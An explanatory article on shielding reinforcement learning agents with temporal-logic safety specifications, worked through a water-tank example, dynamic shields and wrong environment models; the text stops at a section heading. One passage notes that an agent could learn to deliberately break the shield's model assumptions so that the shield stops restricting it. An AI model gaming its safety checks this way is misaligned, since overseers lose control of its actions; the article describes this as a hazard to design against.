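# Shielding reinforcement learning agents with temporal-logic specifications

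## What a shield is and the ideas it rests on

Shielding is a method for keeping a reinforcement learning agent within stated safety rules, both while it learns and afterwards. A reinforcement learning agent is a program that learns a task by trial and error, adjusting its behavior to the rewards that follow its actions. A shield is a separate component that restricts or corrects the agent's actions at run time so that a safety specification holds. Engineers compute the shield in advance from the specification, which is written in a formal language, and a model of the part of the environment that matters for safety. The approach comes from formal methods, the field of computer science that proves properties of hardware and software mathematically.

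### The learning loop and its risks

At each discrete step, an agent observes the current state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a numerical reward. The standard model of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, an initial state, a set of actions, a reward function and a transition function. The transition function gives a probability distribution over next states for each action in a state. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. Its return is the discounted sum of rewards r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return. It doesn't know the transition probabilities at the start and has to learn about them by acting.

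*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) uses the small example of a grid with slippery tiles next to lava. On a slippery tile, the agent slips off course with probability 0.1. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for ending up in the lava. Such a penalty is the usual way to teach an agent what to avoid, but the agent must incur it at least once, and usually many times, to learn from it.

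An agent trained with a penalty may also still act unsafely after it has learned. Suppose a shortcut along the lava leads to the goal with probability 0.9 and into the lava with probability 0.1. With the rewards above, the shortcut is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A safe detour of n extra steps is worth γⁿ, which for γ = 0.99 falls below 0.8 at n = 23. If the detour is at least that long, the optimal policy takes the shortcut and enters the lava one time in ten. Raising the penalty to 5 moves this threshold to 92 extra steps, but the designer needs to know the detour's length to tell whether that is enough.

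Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) proved in *Safe Value Functions* that, in deterministic systems, a large enough finite penalty always makes the optimal controller avoid failure wherever failure is avoidable. But designers often cannot compute the smallest sufficient penalty, and choosing an enormous one can impair exploration or make the numerical problem ill-conditioned. *ROSARL* (2023) also describes how penalties that are too small lead to unsafe behavior, while overly large ones can slow learning. The theorem also applies only to the optimal controller, not to the agent's behavior while it is still learning.

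Reward penalties can work well in experiments, but they don't guarantee safety. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018) reports an attempt to reach zero violations by reshaping the reward, with ten training runs per setting. At every setting, a significant share of episodes still ended in a violation. Pranger and Könighofer's agent, trained without a shield, reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into lava throughout training. Massiani and colleagues, however, point to a benchmark in which penalty methods found controllers that met the constraints and outperformed an algorithm built for constrained learning. Methods that put the safety limit into the optimization as a soft constraint also lack a guarantee, and Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) write in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* that catastrophic failures can still occur in deployment.

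### Writing the rule down

A guarantee requires an exact statement of what must not happen. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), a founding paper of the field, uses linear temporal logic (LTL) for this, a formal language for properties of sequences of events. An LTL formula is true or false of a trace, which is an infinite sequence of steps that records which basic statements hold at each step. LTL combines the ordinary "and", "or" and "not" with temporal operators, chiefly X ("next"), G ("always"), F ("eventually") and U ("until").

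Alshiekh and colleagues build up the formula G(r ∨ Xg) piece by piece. The formula r holds on a trace if r is true at the first step, and Xg holds if g is true at the second step. The disjunction r ∨ Xg holds if at least one of these does. G(r ∨ Xg) then means "at every step, either r holds now or g holds at the next step." Simpler formulas are G(level > 0), "the water level is always above zero", and F(full), "at some point the tank is full".

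Now take an inflow valve that wears out if it switches too often. The rule "once closed, stay closed for three steps" becomes

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

The formula requires that whenever the valve is open at one step and closed at the next, it stays closed for the two steps after that.

The valve rule is a safety property and F(full) is a liveness property, a difference that matters a great deal for shields. Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, call a finite initial part of a trace a bad prefix if every continuation violates the property. A safety property is one where every violating trace has a bad prefix; informally, "something bad never happens". The sequence open, closed, open is a bad prefix for the valve rule. F(full) has no bad prefixes, because a tank that has stood half empty for a year may still fill. This makes it a liveness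 property, since any finite trace can be extended to satisfy it. Adding a deadline changes the class. "The tank fills within ten minutes" is a safety property, because ten minutes without the tank filling is a bad prefix.

Many useful requirements combine safety and liveness. In *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (1987), Alpern and Schneider showed how to split a property, given as a finite-state machine over infinite sequences, into a safety property and a liveness property that together are equivalent to the original. For instance, "keep the brake on until the gate opens" splits into "never release the brake before the gate has opened" and "the gate eventually opens".

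Shields mostly enforce safety properties. Könighofer, Alshiekh and colleagues (2017) explain in *Shield synthesis* that a shield should interfere only when it must. A liveness property never makes interference necessary, because the good event could always happen later, so a shield for such a property would wait forever and enforce nothing. They instead design the shield's corrections to preserve any liveness properties the underlying system already has. More recently, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, built shields for a fragment of LTL that can express both safety and liveness properties.

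### From formula to automaton

Every violation of a safety property shows up after finitely many steps, so a finite-state machine called a safety automaton can detect it. The automaton has a set of states, some marked safe, and a transition function δ. It starts in state q₀ and reads the trace one step at a time, moving from qᵢ to qᵢ₊₁ = δ(qᵢ, σᵢ), where σᵢ is what happened at step i. The trace satisfies the property exactly when the automaton visits only safe states.

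Four safe states and one error state are enough for the valve rule. The automaton starts in the "free" state because the rule takes effect only when an open valve closes.

| State | Meaning | If the valve is open next | If the valve is closed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | closed, and allowed to open | Open | Free |
| Open | open | Open | Closed 1 |
| Closed 1 | closed for one step | Error | Closed 2 |
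| Closed 2 | closed for two steps | Error | Free |

The bad prefix open, closed, open takes the automaton from Free to Open to Closed 1 to Error, which it can never leave. The states record only the part of the valve's history that the rule depends on, which is how long the valve has been closed.

Software can do this translation automatically, but it may need a lot of computation. Kupferman and Vardi note that a formula whose only temporal operators are G and X is always a safety formula, provided negation applies only to basic statements. The valve rule has this form once "if … then" is rewritten as "not … or". Deciding whether an arbitrary LTL formula expresses a safety property is PSPACE-complete, and computer scientists believe such problems are intractable in the worst case. The size of an automaton that catches every bad prefix can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.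 These limits matter less if the critical rules are few and short.

### What a shield needs

The agent controls the valve, so a component that tracks the automaton and blocks every move into Error would enforce the valve rule without any other information. If the tank must also never run dry, the shield has to stop the agent from closing the valve when the water level is low, three steps before any violation would be visible. Closing the valve breaks no rule at that moment, but it commits the agent to three steps without inflow. Whether the tank empties in that time depends on the outflow, which the agent does not control.

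A shield needs a model of how the environment can respond. Alshiekh and colleagues use an abstraction, a simplified model that should allow every behavior the real environment can show, and compute the shield by solving a game in which the environment plays against the agent. The abstraction can be coarse. In their water tank example, the agent's task is to save heating energy, and nobody knows exactly how the heater's energy consumption depends on the water level. The shield's model leaves out the heater because it doesn't affect whether the tank overflows or runs dry.

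A general definition comes from Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. Their shield is a function

shield: Hist × Δ(Act) → Δ(Act),

where Hist is the set of possible histories of a run and Δ(Act) the set of probability distributions over actions. It takes what has happened so far and the agent's current choice, which may be random, and returns the choice to carry out. (Some shields instead give the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses; Heck and colleagues show how to convert between the two forms.) The definition by itself is very weak, as a function that returns every choice unchanged also satisfies it. Two further properties make a shield worth having. It is safe if the combination of shield and agent meets the specification whatever policy the agent follows. And it is maximally permissive if it never alters a policy that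 was safe already.

The function does not take the agent's policy as an input, so the same shield works for an untrained network acting at random and for a finished controller. Its designer does not need to know how the learner works. The only assumption Alshiekh and colleagues make about the learner's interface is that it can take the shield's current state as an extra input. This input is useful in the valve example because an agent that observes only the water level cannot tell Closed 1 from Free, and it is allowed to open the valve in only one of those states.

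Because a shield ignores the learner, it depends heavily on the model. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, stress that every guarantee is relative to that model. If the model treats a dangerous state as harmless, the shield will let the agent enter it. A shield can keep a system out of any state labeled "collision", but it cannot make a camera recognize the obstacle. Someone also has to build the model, which takes skills that most machine learning practitioners do not have. Pranger and Könighofer give this, along with a lack of convenient software, as a reason why applied researchers have so far made little use of shielding despite its well-developed theory.

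### Where the idea came from

The idea of a component that only forbids things predates modern reinforcement learning. In *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, Ramadge and Wonham (1987) modeled systems such as factory lines as generators of event sequences. The theory divides events into controllable ones, which an external supervisor can disable, and uncontrollable ones, which it cannot (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018, *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*). For example, starting a machine would be controllable, but its breaking down would not. The supervisor must keep the event sequence within a specification by disabling controllable events.

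The goal in supervisory control theory is to find the supervisor that leaves the system as much freedom as possible, because one that disables everything would often satisfy the specification but be useless. The theory's central result is that, among all the behaviors that respect the specification and that some supervisor can bring about, there is a unique best one, which contains all the others. Research on shields adopted this requirement and calls it maximal permissiveness. Shielding also faces the theory's main obstacle, which is that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of components. Ten machines with five states each already give a model of about ten million states. Control engineers were unimpressed by the theory at first, and one anonymous reviewer declared that finite automata "have no place in control engineering".

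The word "shield" comes from hardware design. In *Shield Synthesis* (2015), Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues proposed attaching a small extra circuit to designs too complex to verify in full. This circuit enforces a few critical properties and treats the rest of the design as a black box. Their example is a traffic light controller at a crossing of two roads. The roads must never have green at the same time, and both must have red before green switches from one to the other. Earlier enforcement methods halted a faulty program or delayed its outputs until they were shown to be harmless. A traffic light controller can do neither, so the shield has to replace a wrong output immediately.

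A shield should also hand control back quickly. Bloem and colleagues required that after a violation the shield deviate from the design's output for at most k consecutive steps. The 2017 paper on shield synthesis uses a traffic-light example to show how the choice of correction affects the length of the deviation. A faulty controller turns both lights green, then at the next step outputs green for the first road only. One shield corrects the fault by giving green to the second road only. It then has to override the controller again, with red for both roads, because green may not switch directly from one road to the other. Another shield corrects the fault with red for both roads and can pass on the controller's next output unchanged.

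These hardware shields accept arbitrary inputs and need no model of the environment, because a corrected output takes effect at once. But a car heading for a cliff has to be corrected long before it reaches the edge. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore added the abstraction of the environment when they applied shields to reinforcement learning. They also had to ask whether the agent could still learn while a shield kept changing its options. At about the same time, in 2018, Nathan Fulton and André Platzer independently published a related method for continuous systems, which used a theorem prover for verification.

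## A water tank: computing a shield by solving a safety game

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate how to construct a shield with a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 0 and 1 litre of water flows out per second, and 1 to 2 litres flow in per second, but only while the inflow valve is open. Every second, the agent sets the valve to open or closed. It must never let the tank overflow or run dry, and it must keep each valve setting for at least three seconds.

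The specification in LTL has four parts:

G(level > 0)

∧ G(level < 100)

∧ G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

∧ G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

The first two parts require that the tank is never empty or full. The third is the valve rule from the previous section, and the fourth is the same rule for opening.

The flow rates appear in a separate model of the tank, not in this formula. The construction turns the formula and the model into automata, then combines them into a game.

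### The two automata

The valve rule now applies in both directions, so the specification automaton needs six safe states instead of the four in the previous section.

| State | Valve so far | Settings the rule allows next |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, free | closed for at least three seconds | open or closed |
| Open 1 | open for one second | open |
| Open 2 | open for two seconds | open |
| Open, free | open for at least three seconds | open or closed |
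| Closed 1 | closed for one second | closed |
| Closed 2 | closed for two seconds | closed |

Any other setting leads to an error state, and so does a water level that is too low or too high.

The six states are the possible records of the last three valve settings. Of the eight sequences of three settings, the rule excludes open-closed-open and closed-open-closed. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, use the same idea for limits on speed and acceleration. If a car is at position sₜ at step t, its speed is sₜ − sₜ₋₁ and its acceleration is sₜ − 2sₜ₋₁ + sₜ₋₂. An acceleration limit is therefore a rule about three consecutive positions, and it becomes an ordinary safety condition once the model's state includes past positions. They prove that a shield for a rule about k + 1 consecutive positions needs to store only the last k, and that fewer are not enough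 in general. On a road with 100 positions, the shield for an acceleration limit then needs 100² = 10,000 histories instead of a million. If there is also a speed limit, their algorithm can solve that first and drop the histories that already break it.

The automata read labels instead of the full state of the Markov decision process. An observer function f: S → L maps each state in S to a label in L, which removes information that doesn't matter for safety. The specification automaton distinguishes only three labels: below 1 litre, from 1 to 99 litres, and above 99 litres. It moves to the error state on the lowest and highest labels, so the shield will keep the level at least one litre away from the limits in the formula.

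The abstraction automaton describes the physics of the tank. In the figures of the paper's published version, it has 100 states, one for each one-litre band from 0–1 to 99–100. It reads the valve setting and the resulting level. If the tank holds 50 to 51 litres and the valve is closed, the level falls by at most 1 litre in the next second, so the automaton accepts only the same band or the one below. If the valve is open, the level rises by between 1 − 1 = 0 and 2 − 0 = 2 litres, so the automaton accepts the same band or either of the two above it. Any other level leads to a separate error state, which means the real tank has done something the model rules out.

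Formally, an automaton is an abstraction of a Markov decision process if every trace the process can produce keeps the automaton in its safe states. This depends only on which traces are possible, so a designer needs to know the range of the outflow but not how likely each value is.

### The product game

The next step is to combine the two automata into a safety game. Each game state pairs a valve state with a one-litre band, such as "Closed 1, 50 to 51 litres", which gives 6 × 100 = 600 pairs. Alshiekh and colleagues merge all violations of the specification into one error state and all violations of the abstraction into one "paradise" state, bringing the total to 602 states.

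In each round, the agent picks a valve setting, the environment picks the resulting level, and both automata move accordingly. (The general definition in the paper has the environment move first, but the tank is easier to follow in this order.) The agent wins if the game stays in safe states forever. The set of safe states is

F^g = (F × Q_M) ∪ (Q × (Q_M \ F_M)),

where Q and Q_M are the state sets of the specification automaton and the abstraction automaton, and F and F_M are their safe states. In words, a game state is safe if the specification holds or if the tank has departed from the model.

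A departure from the model counts as a win for the agent. If the environment could instead win by dropping the level from 50 litres to 0 in one second, the agent would lose from every state and no shield would exist. The agent therefore only has to win against tanks that behave as the model allows.

### Finding the winning region

Some game states satisfy the specification for now but are already lost, because the environment can force a violation later. The algorithm finds them by working backwards from the error state. As Könighofer and colleagues describe it, the algorithm starts with a set of dangerous states that contains only the unsafe ones, then repeatedly adds every state from which the environment can force a move into the set, whatever the agent does. It stops at a fixpoint, when another round would add nothing. The states outside the set form the winning region W.

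In symbols, the algorithm computes

A₀ = the unsafe states,

Aᵢ₊₁ = Aᵢ ∪ {g : for every action a there is a level l with δ(g, l, a) ∈ Aᵢ},

where δ gives the next game state. Computer scientists call the final set the attractor of the unsafe states. The index also has a meaning, which *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (2014) spells out: from a state in Aᵢ, the environment can force the game into an unsafe state within at most i steps. One can also run the computation from the safe side. *The Theory of Universal Graphs for Infinite Duration Games* (2021) describes the winning region as a greatest fixpoint, which an algorithm reaches by starting with all safe states and removing those where no action is certain to stay inside the set.

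For the tank, it is possible to do this by hand. Between 1 and 99 litres, the first round adds six states. In all of them the agent has to keep the current setting, and one more second of it may already break a limit:

- Closed 1 and Closed 2, at 1 to 2 litres
- Open 1 and Open 2, at 97 to 98 litres and at 98 to 99 litres

The second round adds three more losing states. One is Closed 1 at 2 to 3 litres, because the next second can lead to Closed 2 at 1 to 2 litres. The other two are Open 1 at 95 to 96 and at 96 to 97 litres, where the valve has to stay open and the level can rise by 2 litres. The third round adds none. Whenever the agent is free to choose a setting, at least one of the two is still safe, so none of the "free" states between the limits is losing. Alshiekh and colleagues likewise remark that most states of the game are winning but a few are not.

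*Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) gives the algorithm's running time as O(m), where m is the number of edges in the game graph, so the time is linear in the size of the graph. A program can achieve this by keeping a count, for each state, of the actions it has not yet ruled out. It adds the state to the dangerous set when the count reaches zero, and it never processes an edge twice. The tank's graph has about 3,000 edges that conform to the model, and Alshiekh and colleagues computed the shield in less than a second on a desktop computer. Larger systems can still take a long time, because the graph is a product of two automata and grows with both.

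### The finished shield

The shield follows directly from the winning region. In game state g, it allows the actions

{a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W for every l ∈ L},

which are the actions that lead to a winning state whatever the next level turns out to be. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that this rule is both correct and minimally interfering, given the abstraction. For the tank, it comes down to a few thresholds.

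| Valve state | Level | Allowed settings |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, free | below 2 litres | open |
| Closed, free | 2 to 93 litres | open or closed |
| Closed, free | above 93 litres | closed |
| Open, free | below 4 litres | open |
| Open, free | 4 to 97 litres | open or closed |
| Open, free | above 97 litres | closed |
| Any other | any level the shield lets the tank reach | the current one |

Two of these thresholds appear in the paper. Opening the valve commits the agent to three seconds of inflow. In the worst case, 2 litres per second flow in and nothing flows out. Opening at 93 litres can therefore raise the level to 93 + 3 × 2 = 99, the highest level the specification automaton accepts, so the shield forbids opening above 93 litres. Closing the valve commits the agent to three seconds without inflow, during which up to 1 litre per second flows out. Closing at 4 litres can lower the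 level to 4 − 3 × 1 = 1, so the shield forbids closing below 4 litres.

After those three seconds, the agent can always keep the level safe. The level cannot rise while the valve is closed, and it cannot fall while the valve is open because at least 1 litre per second flows in and at most 1 flows out. The thresholds at 2 and 97 litres come from the same calculation for a single second, since an agent that is free to switch can do so one second later.

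Suppose the valve has been open for a while and the level is 5.2 litres. The agent selects the action that closes the valve, and the shield allows it. Over the next three seconds the level falls to 4.6, 3.7 and 2.9 litres. The agent could now open the valve but leaves it closed, and the level falls to 2.1 and then to 1.4. The shield then forces the valve open, because another second without inflow could take the level to 0.4. Three seconds later the level has risen to 3.4 litres. The valve rule would now let the agent close the valve, but the shield doesn't allow it until the level reaches 4.

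The one-litre bands suit this tank because the level can fall by at most one band per second and rise by at most two. Bands of 5 litres would shrink the game to 6 × 20 + 2 = 122 states, and the shield would be just as safe, but it would block many harmless actions. The model would no longer record where in a band the level is, so it would have to allow for the loss of a whole band every second. It would also have to treat the band from 0 to 5 litres as unsafe, since the level could be below 1 litre there. The agent could then close the valve only at 20 litres or more, and by the same reasoning open it only below 80.

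### Why checking one step ahead is not enough

A simpler filter could check only whether an action might break the specification within the next second. If the tank holds 3.5 litres and the valve has been open for some time, this filter would let the agent close the valve, because the level cannot fall below 2.5 litres in one second. The valve rule then requires two more seconds without inflow. After two seconds in total, the level may have fallen to 1.5 litres. The filter then has to reject both settings, because opening the valve breaks the valve rule and keeping it closed could take the level to 0.5. To prevent this, the filter should have stopped the agent from closing the valve two seconds earlier.

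Alshiekh and colleagues show the same chain of states in an excerpt from their game. They add that the tank might not run low, because the level could stay the same for a second. The shield still has to block the action, since the model allows the worse outcome and the agent could no longer prevent it.

A check that looked three seconds ahead would be enough for the tank, but designers generally don't know in advance how far ahead a check must look. For a car driving toward a wall, an example from Cano and colleagues, this depends on the car's speed. Könighofer and colleagues describe a delivery drone that flies between buildings in a southwest wind. The wind can force a crash in one step from some cells and in two or three steps from others. The backward computation handles all these cases in the same way, because it keeps adding states until it has found every one that is lost.

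The game assumes that the shield always has the correct current game state. In the lecture *Safety and Reliability for Learning Systems*, Ehlers (2019), who co-wrote the tank paper, lists perfect sensing of the system's state among the requirements for using shields in the field. The tank would therefore need a level gauge that never reports the wrong band.

### When the rules change at run time

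The rules for the tank are fixed. If they changed, someone would have to solve a new game, and the agent would have no valid shield in the meantime. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) study a robot whose rules change all the time because it drives through unknown terrain and discovers obstacles only when they come within range of its sensors.

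They assume that designers know all the possible requirements in advance, but not which of them will apply. Each requirement has the form "never leave the set Gᵢ", and the specification at any moment is some combination of these. Computing a shield for every combination beforehand would mean computing 2ⁿ shields for n requirements, and computing a new shield from scratch whenever the specification changes may take too long.

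Before deployment, their method solves one game per requirement and stores the most permissive shield for each. At run time, it takes the shields for the requirements that currently apply and allows only the actions that all of those shields allow.

This intersection can leave the agent without any action, even when each shield alone allows one. Suppose the water tank had to stay between 1 and 7 litres, with one shield against running dry and another against overflowing. At 1.5 litres, with the valve closed and free to open, the first shield allows only opening it, because another second without inflow could take the level to 0.5. The second shield blocks opening it, because three seconds of inflow could take the level to 7.5.

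The method therefore removes such dead ends, then the actions that might lead to them, then any new dead ends that result, and so on. In the small tank this process removes every state, because no controller can keep the level between 1 and 7 litres under these rules. Corsi and colleagues prove that when a shield exists, the method finds the same most permissive shield as a computation from scratch. It is faster because the stored shields have already ruled out many transitions, which leaves a smaller game to solve.

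Their experiments simulated a vehicle with a position, a heading and small random disturbances. The shield has information only about a square area around the vehicle, which they divided into a grid. The coarsest of three grids has 20 × 20 = 400 cells, each of which may or may not contain an obstacle. Computing a shield in advance for every combination of obstacles would require solving 2⁴⁰⁰ games, but their method solves only 400. The preparation took about 3 minutes on the coarsest grid and 19 minutes on the finest.

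They then tested their method on 70 random navigation problems. It was almost always faster than recomputing the shield at every step, and up to five times as fast on the finest grid. Each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds on average. That may still be too slow for a real vehicle, because the simulated one moves in steps of 0.1 seconds, so a three-second update would arrive 30 steps late.

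Switching from one shield to the next is also a problem, because a newly discovered obstacle might leave the robot somewhere the new shield does not cover. Corsi and colleagues treat everything outside the visible area as an obstacle, so each shield keeps the robot within terrain it has already seen. If the new shield doesn't cover the robot's position, the old one stays in use until a later one covers it. They prove that the robot then always has a safe action, as long as the obstacles don't move. But this method sometimes makes the robot too cautious, and in some simulations the robot got stuck.

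Intersecting shields works because every safety specification that a controller can enforce has a single most permissive shield. Ehlers points out that this is not true for properties other than safety. If an agent must eventually reach a goal, a shield can let it delay for ten steps or a thousand, but not forever, so for any shield there is a more permissive one. Ehlers suggests a counter that drops by one each time the agent deviates from a strategy known to reach the goal. When the counter hits zero, the shield enforces that strategy. Reaching the goal resets the counter.

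Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, built shields that can take on new liveness requirements as well as safety requirements at run time. The shields use strategy templates, which compactly represent infinitely many winning strategies and are easy to combine. In their demonstration, a user places new walls and goal tiles in a robot's grid while the robot is moving, and the program updates the shield. A parameter γ controls how strongly the shield pushes the robot toward its goals. The user can raise γ when, for example, the robot urgently needs to reach a charging station.

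Specifications can change in even less predictable ways. Georgescu and colleagues repair a shield's specification during operation when one of its assumptions about the environment turns out to be false. *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (2026) is about agents that receive new goals partway through a task and have to achieve them along with the original ones. The goals are written in LTLf, a version of LTL for finite traces. This problem is 2EXPTIME-hard in general, so the worst-case computation time grows at least doubly exponentially with the length of the formulas. Corsi and colleagues avoid this difficulty by fixing the list of possible requirements in advance and only allowing requirements that keep the robot within a given set of states.

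## The same water tank with a wrong model: what the guarantee covers

The guarantee for the tank's shield consists of two theorems by Alshiekh and colleagues, one on correctness and one on minimal interference. It applies to a real tank only if the model allows every behavior of that tank.

### The two theorems

The correctness theorem assumes that the abstraction covers every trace of the Markov decision process. Under this assumption, every trace s₀a₀s₁a₁… that the process, the shield and the learner can produce together satisfies the specification once the observer function f labels its states, giving (f(s₀), a₀)(f(s₁), a₁)…. The shield also offers the agent at least one action at every step.

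The shield starts in the game's winning region W and offers only actions that keep the game in W. By the definition of W, at least one such action always exists, so the game never leaves W. In every state of W, either the specification still holds or the environment has departed from the abstraction. An environment that the abstraction covers never departs from it, so the specification holds throughout.

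The game must also start in W. If the tank began with 98.5 litres and a valve that had just opened, the agent could not rule out a violation. Könighofer and colleagues note that nobody can compute a shield where no safe action exists, and the practical solution is to lower the safety requirements if possible.

Errors in estimated probabilities do not affect this shield, but they matter for shields that limit the probability of harm. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar correctness result for a set of possible transition probabilities. An agent that has complied with that shield so far can always continue to comply, whichever probabilities in the set are true.

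The minimal interference theorem guarantees that if the shield blocks an action after a finite run, there is a Markov decision process, consistent with that run and the abstraction, in which the action leads to a violation with positive probability, whatever the learner does afterwards.

To prove this, Alshiekh and colleagues construct such a process. At each step, it picks the next state uniformly at random from those the abstraction allows. If the shield blocks an action, the environment has a strategy in the game that forces a violation after that action. Because the specification is a safety property, the violation occurs within finitely many steps, so the random choices have a positive probability of matching the strategy until then.

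The shield stops the agent from closing the valve when the tank holds 3 to 4 litres. If the agent closed it there, the level in the constructed process would either stay in its one-litre band or drop to the band below at each step, each with probability 1/2. With probability 1/8, it would drop three times in a row and fall below 1 litre before the agent could open the valve again. In the real tank, the action that the shield blocks may be harmless. If the outflow never exceeds 0.5 litres per second, closing the valve at 3.5 litres leaves at least 2 litres after three seconds.

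### Models that allow too little or too much

Suppose the water pressure rises and up to 3 litres per second now flow in, while the maximum in the model is still 2. The shield lets the agent open the valve at 93 litres. After three seconds without outflow, the level would reach 93 + 3 × 3 = 102 litres, but the tank holds only 100. The correctness theorem doesn't apply, because this tank can produce traces that the abstraction rules out.

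Now suppose the designer is overcautious and assumes a maximum inflow of 5 litres per second. The shield then forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 99 − 3 × 5 = 84 litres. This is safe because the model still includes everything the real tank can do. The table repeats the calculation for other values. The figures follow from the example's numbers and do not appear in the paper.

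| Assumed maximum inflow (litres per second) | Highest level at which the agent may open the valve | Highest possible level three seconds later, if the true maximum is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 93 | 102 |
| 3 | 90 | 99 |
| 5 | 84 | 93 |
| 32 | 3 | 12 |
| 33 | no shield exists | – |

The overcautious model takes away some of the agent's freedom. If heating were cheapest at around 90 litres, the agent could not keep the level there, because after closing the valve it would have to let the tank drain to 84 before opening it again. At 32 litres per second, the agent has almost no freedom left. It must open the valve below 2 litres and may not open it above 3. At 33, even a tank with 1 litre in it could reach 100 within three seconds of opening. The agent can then neither open the valve safely nor leave it closed forever, so the game has no winning strategy.

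How much this matters in practice depends on the system. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which proposes a competing method, argues that finite abstractions of complex dynamics typically either are too coarse to be useful or have too many states to analyze. It adds that automated abstraction tools often take hours even for simple systems with four dimensions.

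When no shield exists, the designer has a reason to make the model less cautious, which can introduce the more dangerous error. The tank's shield exists only because at least 1 litre per second flows in when the valve is open and at most 1 flows out. If the outflow could reach 1.1 litres per second, the tank could run dry even with the valve permanently open, and an accurate model would yield no shield. A model that set the maximum outflow at 1 would yield a shield, but its guarantee would be false for the real tank. In *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026) warn of the risk that engineers choose assumptions to make a controller possible rather than to describe its surroundings faithfully.

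### When the tank contradicts the model

The shield keeps running after the model has turned out to be wrong, but it can stop restricting the agent. If the valve opens when the tank holds just under 93 litres and the water level is almost 96 a second later, the level has risen by three bands, one more than the abstraction allows. The game therefore moves to the winning "paradise" state and stays there whatever the agent does, so the shield permits every action from then on, including leaving the valve open.

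Even a harmless surprise permanently disables the shield. A jump from 50 to 53 litres poses no danger, but with the shield disabled, an untrained agent could overflow the tank hours later.

*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) criticizes this way of treating assumptions, which is standard in the automatic construction of controllers. The controller must meet its guarantees only if the assumptions hold, so it satisfies the requirement trivially once an assumption fails. In its example, a flight control system is built for fewer than 100 simultaneously arriving planes. When the 101st arrives, the system could stop serving all of them and still meet this requirement.

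A controller may force the assumption to fail. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises to win a match provided no player gets injured, and then injures a player. The tank's agent cannot do this as long as the tank follows the model, because the model always allows the level to stay in the same band. But if the real inflow sometimes exceeds the assumed maximum, opening the valve can make the assumption fail. An agent that earns more reward without restrictions could learn to do this deliberately.

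The shield can easily detect the contradiction, because it already runs the abstraction automaton and only has to raise an alarm when the automaton enters its error state. The correctness proof implies that the specification cannot fail before the abstraction does, but both can fail in the same second. Suppose 2.4 litres per second flow in and the agent opens the valve at 92.1 litres. Over the next three seconds, the level rises to 94.5, 96.9 and 99.3 litres. The first two steps cross two bands each, which the model allows. The third crosses three bands and also exceeds the specification automaton's limit of 99 litres, so the alarm comes too late to prevent the violation.

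After an alarm, something other than the shield has to keep the system safe. Könighofer and colleagues recommend defining a fallback for states outside the winning region, such as braking, landing or allowing only the safest available action. For physical systems, the section on adaptive cruise control describes monitors and fallback controllers that come with proofs. In the tank, a fallback could close the valve when the level jumps from 93 to 96. This breaks the three-second rule but prevents the overflow, since the level cannot rise while the valve is closed. The specification does not rank an overflow as worse than a worn valve, so the designer has to decide in advance which rule to break.

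Resuming the game from the state that matches the new water level would often restore the guarantee. After a jump from 50 to 53 litres, that state is still in the winning region, so the guarantee holds again if the tank follows the model from then on. Designers can also allow for deviations from the model in advance. Bloem and colleagues describe k-resilient controllers, which keep their guarantees if at most k violations of the assumptions occur between sufficiently long periods without any. To tolerate a single second of 3 litres inflow, the tank's shield would have to forbid opening above 92 litres instead of 93, because 92 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 99. *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis* (2015) describes controllers that keep working toward their guarantees even when they can no longer meet them without the environment's help.

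### Repairing the model at run time

A more ambitious response to a contradiction is to correct the model and compute a new shield. Georgescu and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of shield repair on a simulated mine pump, which must run after high water and stay off after methane. They trained agents under the original model's assumption that high water and methane never occur together, then made the two occur together.

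A fixed shield for both rules had a success rate of 100% in training and 0% afterwards. When no action satisfied both rules, it let the agent's choice through, much as the tank's shield does in the paradise state. The repaired shield succeeded in every run, with similar rewards. In the Atari submarine game Seaquest, where oxygen began to drain twice as fast as in the model, the success rate of a fixed shield also fell from 100% to 0%, while the repaired shield stayed at 100%.

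"Success" here means satisfying the repaired rules, which can be weaker than the originals. For instance, the new pump rule requires pumping after high water only if there is no methane. The method also pauses the agent's normal operation during the repair. A real mine would keep flooding in the meantime, so a fallback would still be necessary.

Some repairs can also give up more safety than others. The 2026 paper by Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel describes a controller that grants two components access to a shared data bus, on the assumption that the bus is never locked. When a lock occurred, an earlier repair method dropped both this assumption and the rule against granting access to a locked bus. Assuming instead that the bus always becomes available again eventually would have kept every rule. The corresponding repair for the tank would raise the assumed maximum inflow from 2 to 3 litres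 per second, which keeps all four rules and lowers the opening limit to 90.

### Hazards that the specification leaves out

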